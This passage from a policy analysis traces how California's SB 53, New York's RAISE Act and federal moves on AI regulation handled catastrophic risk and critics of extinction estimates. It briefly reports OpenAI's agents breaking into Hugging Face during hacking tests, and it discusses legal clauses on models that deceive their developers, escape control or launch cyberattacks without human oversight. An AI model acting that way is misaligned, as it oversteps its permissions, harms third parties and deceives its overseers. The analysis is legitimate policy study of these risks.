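Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and summarise their assessments when they release a new model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. All developers of models above a threshold of computing power must report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. They must also not punish safety staff who report serious dangers. The maximum penalty is $1 million per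 violation.

The law doesn't mention extinction, but its preamble names "loss of control" as a possible cause of catastrophe, alongside hacking and biological attacks. In a second analysis, from September 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction, which gives no probability.

Legislators kept catastrophic risk in their bills, but the bills had no extinction probabilities to drop in response to critics. Wiener had already described SB 1047 in terms of weapons and cyberattacks. Drafters might well have chosen terms like "foreseeable" and "material" even if nobody had ever attacked p(doom), because these are ordinary legal language.

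Still, American legislators write probabilities into law when regulators have a method for estimating them. The Clean Air Act, for example, uses a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million as a trigger for tighter limits on some industrial pollutants. The lack of such a method for AI may explain why nobody tried to write a probability into California law. If so, Narayanan and Kapoor would be right about the obstacle, even if their essay didn't influence the drafting.

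Even without the number, someone has to decide whether a one-in-a-million chance of 51 deaths is "material", and legislators left much of that judgement to the companies. Each large developer chooses its own thresholds for dangerous abilities, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if a developer breaks its own framework. A company whose managers put the chance of extinction at 10% and one whose managers put it near zero could therefore both obey the law while taking very different precautions. The second company might find it easier to comply because it had promised less.

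The definition also leaves out part of what the AI Impacts surveys asked researchers to consider. It would cover a sudden extinction caused by a model that had escaped control, but the survey question included permanent disempowerment. People could gradually lose power over their affairs without any single incident that kills more than 50 of them or destroys $1 billion of property.

### What the opponents of SB 53 won

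Changes to a bill during negotiation can show which arguments worked. The committee's September analysis lists 13 ways legislators narrowed SB 53 to meet opponents' concerns. They removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and let companies keep their assessments of internal models out of public view. Nearly all 13 changes concern costs, liability, secrecy, or who has to comply.

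Only a couple of them clearly bear on the evidence for the danger. One exempts information that people could already find in a similar form without using an AI model. If a model explains how to make a poison and a library book does too, the model's explanation doesn't count towards a catastrophic risk. This applies the idea of marginal risk directly, and it is the best example of the demand for evidence shaping the words of a law.

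Legislators also limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. In the July version, a loss of control counted if it damaged "rights in money or property", but in the final version it counts only if it kills or injures someone. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so the break-in would not qualify as a loss of control under the final text. It might have qualified under the earlier one if it cost Hugging Face money.

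Another clause covers models that deceive their developers, but only if the deception occurs outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI had been testing its agents' ability to hack, not their willingness to deceive, so lawyers could argue either way about whether its test was such an evaluation. The law is intended to collect evidence about AI's behaviour, but it might not cover an incident that researchers consider among the best such evidence.

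One change is hard to reconcile with Lofgren's preference for demonstrable risks. The July version covered models that "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", while the final one covers only cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight. Legislators thus kept the danger of an AI system attacking on its own but dropped the more familiar one of criminals using AI to help them hack. They may have reasoned, in line with the marginal-risk test, that criminals had good tools before AI. A simpler explanation is that developers did not want responsibility for what their customers do.

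Legislators lowered the number of casualties in the definition from 100 to 50, which makes it broader, so not every change favoured the industry. If opponents had been persuading them that catastrophe was too speculative to regulate, the definition would probably have become harder to meet.

The industry did not get everything it wanted. According to Industry Insider's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill*, some of its largest companies spent millions on a last-minute campaign against SB 53, while Anthropic supported the bill. But KQED headlined its story *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) also presented the law as good for both business and public safety.

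### New York copies California

New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) compares that version with SB 53. The June version covered "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and applied to developers who spent more than $100 million on computing power.

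Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) says that they replaced much of the text with California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that the two states now define catastrophic risk in the same way and require identical frameworks and transparency reports. The table sets out the versions:

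| Bill | Harm covered | Main duties | Extinction probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | "Critical harm", such as mass casualties from a weapon | Safety plans before training, shutdown ability, outside audits | None |
| SB 53, signed in 2025 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Published frameworks and risk summaries; incident reports within 15 days | None |
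| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | At least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | Safety plans; incident reports within 72 hours | None |
| RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | Same as SB 53 | Same frameworks and transparency reports as SB 53; a new state oversight office | None |

New York's legislators had already chosen to count deaths and dollars before Hochul's negotiations, so her amendments, like Wiener's second bill, did not remove a probability. They made New York's and California's laws more alike, which helps companies that complain about following a different law in every state. That became the main complaint in Washington.

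### A patchwork of laws, and China

In the spring of 2025 Republicans in the House added a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws to a large budget bill. Supporters of the moratorium argued that 50 sets of rules would slow American companies while China caught up. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

The extinction figures played little visible part in the vote. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who led the move to strike the moratorium, wanted states to be able to protect children online and to protect musicians whose voices AI can imitate. Critics of extinction talk had wanted politicians to address present harms like these. Opposition was weaker than the margin suggests, because Senator Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it once it was going to lose.

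Congress had refused to block state AI laws, so in December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against them. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge the laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them. He justified the order by the cost of complying with 50 different sets of rules and by a race with America's adversaries. The order's main example of a harmful state law was Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, so it threatened laws about bias at least as directly as laws about catastrophe.

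Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the president's order. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* describes the signing as part of the dispute over federal and state authority. The order may have encouraged her to bring the act closer to California's law, since matching laws are easier to defend than conflicting ones. Lobbying by AI companies would have pushed her in the same direction, so the timing alone doesn't show how much the order mattered.

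The patchwork argument also influenced California's SB 53. The law overrides any local rule adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically governs how developers manage catastrophic risk, and it lets the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard for reporting incidents. By 2026 Illinois had also passed a bill, SB 315, so companies had a third state to consider.

Federal officials declined to regulate for reasons other than the weakness of the extinction figures, according to Sanger and Volz. Early in the summer of 2026, Trump created a voluntary 30-day safety review for new models that excluded open-source ones. Former officials told the reporters that some people in the administration wanted to do more but did not want to cross him. Constantin (2026), in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*, reports that Trump said his worry was China and put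 the American lead at about a year.

Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six technology companies nineteen days after telling reporters he had no concerns about AI causing human extinction. The Associated Press reported on 29 September 2026 that the companies had agreed to "self-police" their AI development. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

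The accord doesn't clearly support either side. Trump signed a document about superintelligence, so the people who gave the extinction warnings may have had more effect on him than their critics did. But the summer's break-ins had also given him a reason to act, and Amodei and Altman had called for a slowdown two weeks earlier. Trump prefers voluntary rules, so he would also have had good reason to announce some before Congress wrote binding ones.

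### How far each objection got

For each objection, the table gives the best evidence that it had influence and the most plausible rival explanation for that evidence. The last row covers an argument that opponents of regulation often relied on instead of objecting to the figures.

| Objection | Best evidence of influence | Level of traction | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risk is science fiction | Obernolte and Bouverot repeated it | Repeated by officials | Both already preferred other priorities |
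| It distracts from present harms | Lofgren's letter; the Paris statement, which left out catastrophic risk | Repeated; partly adopted at Paris | The French hosts wanted investment |
| No method or evidence supports it | Newsom's veto message; SB 53's exemption for public information | Adopted; may have helped cause the veto | Lobbying and the cost of SB 1047 |
| It cannot be proved wrong | Andreessen's essay, but none of the state laws or the veto message | None visible | Does not apply |
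| It serves the people who state it | Vance's speech in Paris; SB 53's lighter duties for smaller developers | Repeated; possibly adopted | Legislators often try to spare small firms |
| Regulation costs too much, helps China or creates a patchwork | The December 2025 order; New York's rewritten law | Changed outcomes | Trump's and Hochul's own preferences |

The rating for missing evidence is the hardest to settle, because it depends on why Newsom vetoed one bill and signed another, SB 53. House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024) quotes Lofgren as saying that any framework for AI risk should be "based on empirical data", and she could reasonably feel that he had listened. By the time he signed SB 53, he also had the expert report he had requested, which Wiener said emphasised growing evidence of severe risks.

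But the burden on developers had changed even more than the evidence. Under SB 1047, a developer's first violation could have brought a fine of up to 10% of what it spent on computing power to train the model, and later violations up to 30%. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum fines would have been $10 million and $30 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. SB 53 also dropped the state board, the mandatory audits and the requirement that developers maintain the ability to shut down their models. Newsom's decisions are at least as consistent with wanting a less burdensome bill as with wanting better evidence.

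California gave the evidence more weight in September 2026, when Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent assessments of AI systems' safety risks. A year earlier, legislators had removed independent audits from SB 53. In *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from his office, Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, says that people had learned "just this week" that powerful AI systems posed "real threats to humanity". He had introduced the bill in early 2025, so that week's news can't have prompted it, but it may have made the bill easier to sign.
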